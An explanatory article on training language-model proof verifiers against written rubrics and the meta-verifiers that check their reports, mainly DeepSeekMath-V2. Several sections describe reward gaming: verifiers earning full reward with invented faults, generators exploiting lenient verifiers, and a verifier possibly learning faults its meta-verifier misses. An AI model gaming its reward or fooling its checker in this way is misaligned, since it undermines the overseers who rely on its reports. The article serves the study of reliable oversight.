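# Language-model verifiers trained on written rubrics, and the meta-verifiers that check them

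## What these verifiers judge and why a rubric is used

A verifier is a language model that reads text, usually written by another language model, and judges whether it meets a written standard, called a rubric. The text may be a proof, a computer program, a legal argument or an answer to a medical question. The verifier returns a verdict, usually with a list of the faults it found and a score. Since 2025, developers have trained models specifically for this job, most prominently in mathematics. Some have added a second model, the meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's report and checks whether the reported faults are real. People use verifiers to grade models, to pick the best of several answers, and to provide a training signal for other models.

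### Structural and semantic properties

Suppose a company requires every factual claim in an answer to carry a citation. A short program can check this by looking for a citation marker at the end of each sentence. This kind of property is structural, because the program can check it without understanding the sentences, and it gives the same result every time. Suppose the company also requires each cited document to support the claim beside it. This property is semantic, because someone has to read the claim and the document and compare them, which a search for patterns can't do. The validity of a step in a proof is also semantic, since the words "it follows that f is continuous" look the same whether or not it follows.

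A structural requirement can sometimes replace a semantic one. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025), which proposes a protocol for training models to meet written requirements, gives the example of replacing "well-supported claim" with a rule that every factual statement must cite a provided document. This makes checking easy and exact, but it weakens the requirement, because an answer can cite a document after every sentence and still misreport every document it cites.

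A question can take understanding to answer without being a matter of opinion. Deciding whether a proof step is valid takes understanding, but there is a fact of the matter, whereas whether the proof is elegant depends on the reader. Agreement among expert graders roughly fits this distinction. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. All the judges were former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in its national selections. About a tenth of the proofs were graded by two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. For *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians wrote research-level problems and graded the solutions. A small regrading exercise found about 90% agreement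 on how far a solution had got, but more variable agreement on questions such as whether it contained a useful insight.

If the two judges err independently, the 10% disagreement that Dekoninck and colleagues report implies that each is wrong about 5% of the time. A perfect verifier would then agree with a single judge's labels on only about 95% of proofs, so a test that uses these labels cannot separate very good verifiers from perfect ones.

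### Older ways of checking, and where each stops

The easiest way to check a mathematical answer is to compare the final result with a known one. A program can do this by matching strings or simplifying expressions. Much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning comes from training models with this kind of check, which is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that this check is not enough, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning and many theorems have no final answer to match.

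How often the first problem occurs depends heavily on the model. Dekoninck and colleagues collected solutions that reached the known correct answer and asked their judges whether the reasoning was sound. When a correct proof was also required, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Both are 2025 models, but the problem persists. GPT-5.4, the best performer in Schmitt and colleagues' tests, scored 75% on questions with final answers and gave complete solutions to 49% of the proof problems. The two sets of questions differ, so the 26-point gap does not measure the share of right answers with wrong reasoning. The rate may be much higher for small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of correct answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, though that range depends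 on the cut-off chosen for the paper's reasoning-quality score.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle check proofs written in a formal language, and a proof that compiles is guaranteed to be correct. Language-model verifiers offer no such guarantee. But somebody has to write the formal proof, and general-purpose models were poor at this in 2025. On problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many in ordinary mathematical prose as the best formal system did in Lean. Specialised systems have narrowed the gap, with Seed-Prover solving five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. Even if formal proving became easy, a person would still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended one, because the guarantee covers only the theorem as formalised. Most arguments outside mathematics and software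 also have no formal version.

The third older method measures which outputs people prefer rather than which are correct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare several outputs for the same prompt. Developers train a reward model to predict the raters' rankings, then train the language model to score well with the reward model. This works for tone and general helpfulness, where the goal is to produce what people prefer. It works poorly for correctness, because style sways the raters and they cannot always tell whether a technical claim is true. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports these problems with ratings of code reviews. The reward model learns to reward a mixture of style and apparent correctness, and people cannot identify the criterion it applies because nobody wrote one down.

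### The rubric, the verifier, the meta-verifier and self-critique

A rubric lists the criteria to assess and describes the levels of performance. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, takes this definition from educational measurement. A holistic rubric gives one overall score, while an analytic rubric scores each criterion separately. The judgment on each criterion may be a yes or no, a position on an ordered scale, or a choice among unordered categories.

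Even in mathematics, the term "valid proof" doesn't specify how much a proof may omit or how serious an error must be to invalidate it. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test of verifiers on olympiad-level solutions, counts a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or builds on an earlier one, and a solution as wrong if any step is wrong. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which covers undergraduate and doctoral proofs, separates fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones such as slips of notation. A proof with one misprinted symbol could fail under the first standard and pass under the second. A written rubric settles such cases in advance, both for the experts who label the examples and for the model that learns from them. It also requires the verifier to base its score on specific faults, which someone else can then check.

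Judges given the same rubric can still disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch gave two current models the same yes-or-no criteria for grading research reports, and across 5,586 verdicts from the two models, they agreed 78.5% of the time. Corrected for chance, that is a kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. Those models were following a rubric in their instructions, and training a model on expert labels for one particular rubric is an attempt to get better judgments than instructions alone produce.

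A verifier can correctly reject a proof while citing a fault that the proof does not contain. For instance, it may point to a division by zero that appears nowhere in the proof. Checking only the verdict would miss this invented fault, which misleads anyone who tries to repair the proof. The meta-verifier therefore receives the problem, the proof and the verifier's report, and judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score.

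In self-critique, a model assesses its own output without outside information such as a reference answer, test results or another judge's assessment. This can help because finding an error is often easier than avoiding one, so a model that rereads its work may catch what it missed. But whatever caused the error may also cause the model to overlook it on rereading. McAleese and colleagues reviewed the work up to 2024 and concluded that self-correction had succeeded more clearly when the model received extra information at the correction stage.

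### Measuring a verifier

A verifier can go wrong by rejecting valid outputs or by accepting invalid ones, and one needs a number for each. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid outputs that it accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid outputs that it rejects. Balanced F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

This differs from the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For example, two hypothetical verifiers might each judge the same 100 outputs, of which 80 are valid and 20 are invalid.

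| | Lenient verifier | Careful verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs accepted, of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Invalid outputs rejected, of 20 | 4 | 15 |
| TPR | 95% | 80% |
| TNR | 20% | 75% |
| Plain accuracy | 80% | 79% |
| Balanced F1 | 33% | 77% |

The lenient verifier accepts 16 of the 20 invalid outputs. It has an excellent TPR, and it scores highest on plain accuracy because most of the outputs are valid. An ordinary average of its two rates would still give it 57.5%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two rates, so a verifier that accepted everything would score zero.

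Real verifiers resemble the lenient one. On Kong and colleagues' 888 proofs, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a TPR of 95.2% and a TNR of 38.7%, for a balanced F1 of 55.0. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker models in their test marked nearly every step as correct. They report that Llama-3.3-70B's TPR and TNR averaged 54.3% and its balanced F1 was 18.4%. These figures imply that it passed about 98% of correct steps and caught about 10% of wrong ones.

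### A verifier as the source of reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted slightly to make high-reward outputs more likely. Here the model being trained, called the generator, writes several proofs of the same theorem. The verifier scores each proof against the rubric, and the scale may be as coarse as 1, 0.5 or 0. The training algorithm then shifts the generator towards the proofs that scored better than the rest, and the process repeats over thousands of problems. The generator is trained to maximise the verifier's expected score, whether or not its proofs are valid. If the verifier passes some kind of invalid proof, the generator receives full reward for writing it and will write more of them. A low true negative rate (TNR), which means the verifier passes many invalid proofs, is therefore worse in training than in a one-off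 test, because training makes the proofs that the verifier wrongly passes more common.

### Earlier verifiers and critics

Training one model to check another predates the current rubric-based systems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model write 100 solutions to each school arithmetic problem and trained a second model to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. Picking the top-ranked solution helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The only training label was whether the final answer was right, so, as the researchers acknowledged, the verifier also learned to approve some flawed reasoning. Performance fell when the verifier had more than 400 solutions to choose from, and the researchers suggested that a wider search finds solutions that fool it. Researchers then moved to process reward models,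 which score each step. According to Pandit and colleagues, these models measure whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step is correct, and attention has since turned to verifiers that write out their reasoning.

*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduced written rubrics into the training of judges. Its team used GPT-4 to expand 50 hand-written rubrics into 1,000 and to produce 100,000 responses with feedback and scores, then trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the result. On 45 rubrics, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with those of human raters, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. But the model needed a reference answer for comparison, its training feedback and scores came from another language model, and many of its rubrics concerned qualities such as humour or formality. The proof verifiers of 2025 work without a reference answer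 and were trained on labels from mathematicians.

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model, to write critiques of computer code. To get examples with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than contractors who spent around fifty minutes reviewing each example. It also reported bugs that were not there, less often than ChatGPT without the special training but much more often than humans, and the researchers called the rate "still quite high". Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. Contractors who worked with the critic and removed its bad comments reported fewer false bugs than the critic alone, and a meta-verifier is a model that takes over this job of removing bad comments.

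### What developers claim

Ball asserts that verifiers trained on explicit rubrics, with meta-verification, provide "more reliable evaluation than self-critique". This statement combines three claims that each need a different kind of evidence.

1. Rubric-trained verifiers judge semantic properties reliably. The test is their TPR and TNR against expert labels, on outputs that they did not see in training and that are hard enough to contain subtle errors.

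2. Meta-verification makes the verifier's reasons trustworthy. Counting verdicts cannot establish this. Somebody has to compare the reported faults with the text.

3. Such verifiers beat self-critique. Both methods have to judge the same outputs, and preferably start from the same underlying model, or else the comparison may only show that one model is stronger than the other.

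## How a verifier and its meta-verifier are trained

DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes and checks proofs, in November 2025. To build it, Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier to give proofs the same scores that experts gave them. They found that the verifier could earn full reward while giving false reasons for its scores, so they added a meta-verifier to check the reasons.

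### The rubric and the expert scores

The verifier gives every proof one of three scores:

- **1** if the proof is complete and correct, with every step clearly shown.
- **0.5** if the proof is sound overall but omits details or contains minor errors.
- **0** if the proof contains a fatal error or a severe gap, or does not address the problem.

A proof that relies on a result from a paper cannot score 1 unless it also proves that result. This rule is stricter than ordinary mathematical practice, where authors routinely cite published theorems, so a research mathematician might accept some proofs that score below 1. Shao and colleagues don't explain the rule, but it makes sense when a language model is writing the proofs, because the model may misremember a theorem or cite one that doesn't exist.

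To get proofs to score, the team collected 17,503 problems from the contest archive of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests, and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek model that had not been optimised for theorem proving wrote the proofs. It tended to write short proofs with many errors, so the team had it revise its work over several rounds. The revisions probably helped the verifier too, since a verifier trained only on glaring errors gets little practice at finding subtle ones.

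Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs across areas such as algebra and number theory. Each training example contains a problem, a proof and the expert's score. Shao and colleagues do not say how many proofs the experts scored or how often two experts agreed, so nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how noisy the labels are. Judges in Dekoninck and colleagues' study agreed on about 90% of proofs with only two options, and a third option gives experts more room to disagree.

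### Rewarding the right score

The verifier started as a DeepSeek model already trained on mathematical and coding problems. For each example, it reads the problem, the proof and the rubric, then writes a report that ends with a score. The report goes through the key steps and any others that look doubtful, explains why each is right or wrong, and describes how each error affects the proof.

Two rewards shape these reports. The format reward is 1 if the report contains certain fixed phrases and a score in the prescribed place, and 0 otherwise. A program can check this structural property. The score reward compares the verifier's score, s′, with the expert's score, s:

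R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

The score reward is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a score one level off, and 0 for a score two levels off. The total reward is the format reward multiplied by the score reward.

This formula penalises a verifier as much for giving 1 to a worthless proof as for giving 0 to a perfect one, although the first mistake does more harm if the verifier is later used to train a generator. The formula also rewards a verifier for choosing a middle score when it is unsure. Suppose that, as far as the verifier can tell, a proof has a 45% chance of deserving 0, a 10% chance of deserving 0.5 and a 45% chance of deserving 1. A score of 0 or 1 has an expected reward of 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.50. A score of 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55. So a verifier that has no idea whether the proof is right does best by giving it 0.5, the score for a nearly correct proof.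 In general, the best choice is the median of the scores that the proof might deserve, weighted by probability.

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The verifier writes several reports on the same proof, and the algorithm compares each report's reward with the average for the group. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a general-purpose model that DeepSeek released soon afterwards, gives the formula as

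advantage of report i = R_i − mean(R)

Training makes reports with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The experts therefore only need to score each proof, not write example reports for the verifier to imitate.

### Right scores with invented faults

A verifier that chooses among three scores can get the score right without finding the error. It might base the score on superficial signs, since a short proof of a very hard problem is usually wrong. Suppose the fifth step of a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, and an expert has given the proof 0. The verifier wrongly reports that the induction in the second step has no base case, and also gives the proof 0. Because its score matches the expert's, the report receives full reward. GRPO then makes the whole report more likely, including the invented fault.

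The score is in effect the verifier's final answer, so rewarding it has the same weakness as rewarding final answers in mathematics, where a correct answer can come from wrong reasoning. Shao and colleagues say the problem arises with flawed proofs, because a verifier can give the correct low score but justify it with invented faults. The correct score for a valid proof is 1, which invented faults would not help justify.

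### An earlier attempt: DeepSeek-GRM's meta RM

Another DeepSeek team had already trained a second model to check a judge. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge, DeepSeek-GRM, which scores answers to all kinds of requests from 1 to 10. For each request, it writes its own criteria, which the team calls principles, instead of using a fixed rubric. It then criticises the answers against those criteria. In training, it received a reward of 1 when it scored the best answer highest and −1 when it did not. When there was only one answer, its score had to match the known score.

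This reward also ignores the judge's reasons for its verdict, and the team saw signs of the problem this can cause. To collect examples for the initial training, they sometimes told the judge which answer was best. Some of the critiques it then wrote took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, because it could give the correct verdict without working it out.

DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers many times, writing new criteria each time, and vote by adding up the scores. Some of these judgments are poor, so Liu and colleagues trained a meta reward model ("meta RM") to filter them. It reads each judgment's criteria and critique and returns a number estimating whether the judgment is correct. With 32 judgments per question, voting with all of them gave an overall score of 71.0 on tests of picking the better answer. Voting with only the 16 judgments that the meta RM rated highest gave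 72.8. Using only the top-rated judgment gave 71.5, so the meta RM was more useful for discarding bad judgments than for finding the best one.

Unlike a meta-verifier, the meta RM was trained to predict whether a judgment's scores agreed with the known answer. No person read the critiques, so a judgment with the right scores and invented faults would count as correct. This training can improve verdicts, as the gain of 1.8 points suggests, but it does not ensure that the reasons are true, which requires someone to label the reasons themselves.

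### The meta-verifier and its rubric

Shao and colleagues had experts read the first verifier's reports together with the problems and proofs, and rate each report 0, 0.5 or 1. The team then trained the meta-verifier on these ratings, using the same two kinds of reward as before, one for format and one for closeness to the expert's rating. The meta-verifier writes its own analysis of the report before rating it.

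The rubric for rating reports covers four things:

- **Restatement:** whether the proof really contains what the report attributes to it.
- **Defects:** whether each reported fault exists, and whether the report explains it accurately.
- **Expression:** whether the report's wording is accurate.
- **Score:** whether the score fits the reported faults under the rubric for proofs.

The meta-verifier grades a verifier's report mainly on whether the faults it names in the proof are real. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier need not solve the problem or decide whether the proof is correct, and it must disregard anything the report says in the proof's favour. The report gets 0 if all the faults it names are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are founded, or the report names none, the meta-verifier also checks the report's wording and the score it gives the proof. It then gives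 the report 0.5 if it finds a problem with either and 1 if it doesn't.

This scale is coarse. A report with nine real faults and one invented fault gets the same rating as a report with one real fault and nine invented ones. The rule also encourages short reports. Once the verifier has found one fatal error, the right score is 0 and reporting a second fault doesn't change it, but the rating drops by half if the second fault is unfounded. Shorter reports contain fewer false claims, as with CriticGPT, but they may also leave out errors that someone repairing the proof needs to know about. Shao and colleagues don't report whether the number of faults per report changed.

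### The combined reward

The team went back to training the verifier, now with the meta-verifier's rating, R_meta, as a third factor in the reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Suppose, for example, that the expert score for a proof is 0 and the verifier writes four reports on it, all in the right format. The numbers follow from the formulas above if the meta-verifier applies its rubric correctly.

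| Report | R_score | R_meta | Reward before meta-verification | Reward after | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, one real fatal fault | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.625 |
| Score 0, one real fault and one invented fault | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| Score 0, only invented faults | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.375 |
| Score 1, no faults found | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.375 |

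Before meta-verification is added, the algorithm equally reinforces all three reports that give the bad proof a score of 0, whatever faults they name. Afterwards, it reinforces the fully accurate report most and discourages the report that names only invented faults, whose reward is now no higher than that of the report that passed the proof.

The last row shows why the reward multiplies R_score and R_meta instead of averaging them. The proof is worthless, but the meta-verifier gives the report a rating of 1 because the report finds no faults. The average would be 0.5, while the product is 0 because R_score, which depends on the expert's score, is 0.

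In this second round, the team trained the verifier on both the experts' scores for proofs and their ratings for reports. The resulting model can score proofs or rate reports, depending on its instructions.

### The rise from 0.85 to 0.96

Shao and colleagues tested the change on proofs held out of training. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

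Because only three ratings are possible, these averages limit how many reports could have been deficient. If every deficient report got 0, then 15% of reports were deficient before and 4% after. If every deficient report got 0.5, the shares were 30% and 8%. The averages also include reports that name no faults, which usually get 1 whether or not the proof is correct. If half of the reports named no faults and all of those got 1, the other half averaged 0.70 before and 0.92 after. The true share of reports that name no faults is not public, but any share above zero would mean that the reports that did name faults were rated lower than the overall averages suggest.

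A more serious problem is that the meta-verifier that graded the reports had also supplied part of the reward, so training had pushed the verifier to write reports that the meta-verifier would rate highly. The verifier may have stopped inventing faults, or it may have learned to invent faults that the meta-verifier misses, and either would raise the average. Experts could tell these apart by rating reports from before and after the reward changed, without knowing which were which. Shao and colleagues report no such comparison, and they don't say how often the meta-verifier agrees with experts on unseen reports. Much of the improvement is probably real, since the meta-verifier was trained on expert ratings and the old reward did nothing to discourage invented faults. But 0.96 probably overestimates the quality that experts would find.

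The result also concerns only the verifier's reasons, since its scores were no more accurate than before. This is perhaps because the verifier was already finding most of the errors it could, and the new reward mainly stopped it from adding false ones. Someone who uses only the scores, such as a developer training a generator on them, gains nothing directly. The change helps people who read the reports, such as a mathematician repairing a proof. It also helps a model that revises its own proofs in response to a list of faults, because an invented fault can lead it to change a correct step.

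### Errors that the report misses

By design, the meta-verifier judges only the faults listed in the verifier's report, so it can't detect errors that the report missed. If a report finds no errors, the meta-verifier is instructed to treat the report's analysis of errors as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. This makes its task easier, because finding missed errors would require searching the whole proof, which is the verifier's job.

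During training the expert's score makes up for this, as the last row of the table shows. When people use the verifier on a new proof, there is no expert score, and a report that passes the proof will also pass the meta-verifier. The meta-verifier can then only overturn rejections. To see what this does to accuracy, suppose that a user accepts a proof whenever the verifier accepts it or the meta-verifier overturns the rejection. Let a be the share of mistaken rejections that the meta-verifier overturns, and b the share of correct rejections that it overturns. The new rates are

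new TPR = TPR + a × (1 − TPR)

new TNR = TNR × (1 − b)

Overturning rejections can only raise the true positive rate and lower the true negative rate. How much the meta-verifier helps depends on the verifier. Suppose it overturns 75% of mistaken rejections and 5% of correct ones for both the careful and the lenient hypothetical verifiers from the earlier comparison of measures.

| | Careful verifier | Lenient verifier |
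|---|---|---|
| TPR, before and after | 80% → 95% | 95% → 99% |
| TNR, before and after | 75% → 71% | 20% → 19% |
| Balanced F1, before and after | 77% → 81% | 33% → 32% |

Meta-verification improves the careful verifier because that verifier had many mistaken rejections to correct. The lenient verifier gets slightly worse, because it rarely rejects anything and mostly errs by accepting bad proofs. Many models that researchers have tested as verifiers are lenient, so meta-verification alone would do little for them.

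b may be higher than the meta-verifier's own error rate, because even a meta-verifier that works perfectly will overturn a correct rejection if the verifier names only an invented fault. The user will then accept a bad proof. Training the verifier to give true reasons makes this less common. The verifier can still miss an error entirely, so DeepSeek runs it many times on the same proof, in the hope that one run will find what the others missed.

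### Checking a report against an expert's annotation

A meta-verifier can catch errors that the verifier missed if it has a description of them. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier with a meta-verifier of this kind, which rewards each of the verifier's reports according to how well it agrees with an expert's account of the proof. If the expert has written that the fourth step fails because a series may diverge, the meta-verifier can detect that a report that doesn't mention the fourth step has missed this error. The meta-verifier mostly has to compare two descriptions of the same error, which takes less mathematical skill than judging from the proof alone whether an objection is right.

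The drawback is that an expert has to describe the errors in every proof, which takes longer than scoring it, and the method does not work on proofs that no expert has read. DeepSeek's meta-verifier needs only the problem, the proof and the report, so once it is trained it can check reports on any number of new proofs.

Expert annotations can also omit real errors. If a verifier finds one of these, a comparison with the annotation may count it as invented, and training would then discourage the verifier from finding errors that experts miss. DeepSeek's meta-verifier does not use an annotation, so it could recognise the error as real, but it may also accept a plausible objection that an expert would reject. Annotations are therefore the better source of reward for proofs that experts have already studied, but only the check without a reference can keep up with a generator that constantly writes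 new proofs.

### Who checks the meta-verifier

The meta-verifier can make mistakes, and so could a third model that checked it. Instead of adding another model, Shao and colleagues rely on human experts, whose ratings of reports were used to train the meta-verifier. When DeepSeek later used the meta-verifier to help label new proofs automatically, it took a majority vote over several ratings of the same report. Voting reduces the effect of random errors but doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

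An extra level of checking is worthwhile if the checker's task is easier than the task it checks. Shao and colleagues concluded that reviewing a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that language models need fewer examples to learn to review faults than to find them. They drew these conclusions while using verifier reports to help experts label proofs, but they give no measurements for either claim.

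There is good reason to expect that checking a verifier's report is easier than checking the proof, because the meta-verifier has fewer steps to examine. If a verifier wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, it will pass only 0.98^40, or about 45%, of valid 40-step proofs. A meta-verifier with the same error rate per step has to check only the step flagged in the report, so it will recognise a false alarm 98% of the time.

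How much the report simplifies the meta-verifier's task depends on the fault it describes. If the report gives a counterexample to a lemma, the meta-verifier can check it by calculation. If the report calls the lemma false without giving a counterexample, the meta-verifier has to work out whether it is false, which may be as hard as anything in the proof. If the reported fault is a missing case, the meta-verifier has to read the rest of the proof to see whether the case comes up elsewhere. If the fault is that the proof omits too much detail, the meta-verifier has to decide whether the omission is minor or severe, and experts could disagree about that.

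The calculation above also assumes that the two models make independent mistakes, which is probably false. A model that has wrongly learned that a theorem requires a continuous function may report that the proof never established continuity. A similar model reviewing that report may have learned the same error and confirm the fault. The overlap is especially large in DeepSeekMath-V2, because the combined training produced one model that does both jobs, and DeepSeek's most intensive contest runs used a single model to write the proofs as well as check them. Reviewing one specific claim with fresh instructions should still catch careless mistakes, such as a report that misquotes the proof, but it is much less likely to catch mistakes caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. A meta-verifier from a different developer might share fewer of these gaps, but Shao and colleagues did not test one.

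### What later DeepSeek models kept

DeepSeek reused the method within weeks, but only in part of its next release. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek trained an experimental variant called Speciale only on reasoning problems, using the dataset and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2 as part of that training. For the main model, fixed rules set the reward for reasoning tasks and tasks that require software tools. For general requests, a language model judged the answers using a separate rubric for each request.

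In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained judges its own answers against rubrics on tasks that rules and test cases can't check. This replaces the separate reward model that DeepSeek used to train to output a number, and DeepSeek trains the model's judging and answering together. According to the report, this arrangement gives "highly robust scoring" from a small number of human annotations, but its description of the judge gives no accuracy figures to support this and mentions no meta-verifier. DeepSeekMath-V2 had already combined answering and judging in one model, but its developers had a meta-verifier trained on expert ratings of the verifier's reports.

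V4 still uses the self-verification method from DeepSeekMath-V2 in its most compute-intensive procedure for formal proofs. The model writes solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, filters them with this method, and uses the ones that pass to guide a search for a proof in Lean. If the verifier passes a bad solution, it wastes search time, and if it rejects a good one, it removes a useful guide. Neither mistake can get an invalid formal proof accepted, because Lean checks the result.

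## Repeated checks and automatic labelling

A verifier that misses an error on one reading may find it on the next, because a language model picks its words partly at random and so writes a different report each time. Developers therefore collect many reports on the same proof and combine them. DeepSeek used this method to label new training proofs without experts, and other teams use it to decide whether to accept a proof. The method works better when the reports contain different mistakes.

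### DeepSeek's labelling procedure

As a generator improves, the errors in its proofs become harder to find. The verifier needs labelled examples of these newer proofs to keep up, but experts take longer to score them. Shao and colleagues therefore moved from experts helped by verifier reports to automatic labelling:

1. The verifier writes n independent reports on the proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each report that gives a score of 0 or 0.5, and does so m times. The report counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm its findings.
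3. The procedure finds the lowest score that any report gave. If at least k valid reports gave that score, it becomes the proof's label.
4. If no valid report names a fault, the proof gets the label 1.
5. The team discards any remaining proof or sends it to experts.

For example, suppose n = 5, m = 3 and k = 2, and the fifth step of a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero.

| Report | Score | Fault named | Assessments that confirm it | Valid |
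|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | None | Not assessed | – |
| B | 0 | Division by zero | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | Missing base case (invented) | 1 of 3 | No |
| D | 0 | Division by zero | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| E | 1 | None | Not assessed | – |

The lowest score is 0 and two valid reports gave it, so the proof gets the label 0, even though the other three reports missed the error. If report D had missed it too, only one valid report would support the 0, and the proof would be discarded or go to an expert. If report B had also missed it, the only fault left would be the invented one in report C, which the meta-verifier rejected, so the bad proof would get the label 1.

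An invented fault can also make the team lose a usable example. If B and D had each given 0.5 and C had given 0, no valid report would have supported the lowest score. The proof would have received no label, even though two reports had correctly described the error.

In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues used only automatic labels. They write that "quality checks" showed the labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but give no figures. They also don't give the values of n, m and k, so nobody outside DeepSeek can estimate how often the procedure mislabels a proof.

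### Errors that no report finds

The chance that a flawed proof gets the label 1 depends on how often a single report finds its error. The table below uses n = 10 and k = 2. It assumes that the reports are independent, that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes, and that every report that finds the error gives the same score.

| Chance that one report finds the error | Labelled as flawed | Discarded or sent to experts | Labelled 1 |
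|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1% | under 1% |
| 10% | 26% | 39% | 35% |
| 1% | under 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The second row shows how the procedure can improve a verifier. A single report finds this kind of error one time in ten, but about a quarter of the proofs that contain it still get a correct label. Training on those proofs rewards every report that finds the error, so the next verifier should find it more often. With n = 64 reports, the procedure would correctly label 99% of proofs with this kind of error.

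More reports do not help in the last row, where the verifier never finds the error. The proof enters the training data labelled as perfect. Training then discourages the verifier from finding the error, as it does with errors that experts overlook, because a report that gives the proof a 0 receives no reward. An expert could correct the label, but experts labelled no proofs in the last two rounds.

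### Accepting only when every pass accepts

DeepSeek's procedure lets a few reports outvote the rest, provided that the meta-verifier confirms them. Pessimistic verification is a stricter and simpler rule, which accepts a proof only if every pass of the verifier accepts it. If the passes were independent and every valid proof had the same chance of acceptance, as did every invalid one, the rates after n passes would be

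TPR after n passes = TPR^n

TNR after n passes = 1 − (1 − TNR)^n

The true negative rate would quickly approach 100%, but the true positive rate would fall sharply, because each pass is another chance to reject a valid proof by mistake.

Kong and colleagues tested their trained verifier on 94 proofs held out of training, first with one pass and then with eight, accepting a proof only if all eight passes accepted it. The last column of the table comes from applying the formulas above to their one-pass rates.

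| | One pass, measured | Eight passes, measured | Eight independent passes, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 81.4% | 79.4% | 19% |
| TNR | 77.0% | 85.0% | over 99.9% |
| Balanced F1 | 79.1% | 82.1% | 32% |

The measured rates are far from those calculated for independent errors, so the verifier must often repeat its mistakes on the same proofs. A single pass accepts 23% of invalid proofs, and 15% are accepted by all eight passes. About two-thirds of the invalid proofs that get past one pass therefore get past all eight. The verifier also wrongly rejects mostly the same valid proofs each time, since seven more passes lowered the TPR by only 2 points.

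The sample is small. The eight-pass rates are consistent with a split of 34 valid and 60 invalid proofs. If that is the split, the extra passes caught about five more invalid proofs and wrongly rejected about one more valid proof. The exact size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but chance could not plausibly explain a difference in TPR between 79% and 19%.

Repetition stops helping when the verifier almost always accepts the invalid proofs that remain. Let q be the chance that one pass accepts a particular invalid proof. The share of invalid proofs that survive n passes is then the average of q^n. Eight passes remove almost all proofs with a q of 0.5 but none with a q of 1. Kong and colleagues' figures would arise, for example, if the verifier always missed the errors in 15% of invalid proofs and had about a 9% chance of missing them in each of the others on any one pass. In that case,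 passes beyond the eighth would catch almost nothing more.

Clustering also makes pessimistic verification usable. False rejections fall on the same valid proofs each time, so repeated passes reject few additional ones. If false rejections were spread evenly, eight passes would reject four-fifths of the valid proofs.

Some of this clustering may come from the labels. If an expert overlooked an error and called a proof valid, eight correct rejections would be counted as the same mistake made eight times. But undetected errors are probably the larger problem for automatic labelling. If half of a set of new proofs were invalid, Kong and colleagues' eight-pass rates imply that about 16% of the accepted proofs would be invalid. DeepSeek's verifier and procedure are different, so its percentage could be higher or lower.

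### Checking a proof in pieces

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced pessimistic verification as a method in its own right in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, and tested three versions on general-purpose models. The simple version checks the whole proof n times. The vertical version splits the proof into short blocks of lines and tells the model to concentrate on one block in each check. The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Three rounds need at most seven checks, and an obviously bad proof needs only one.

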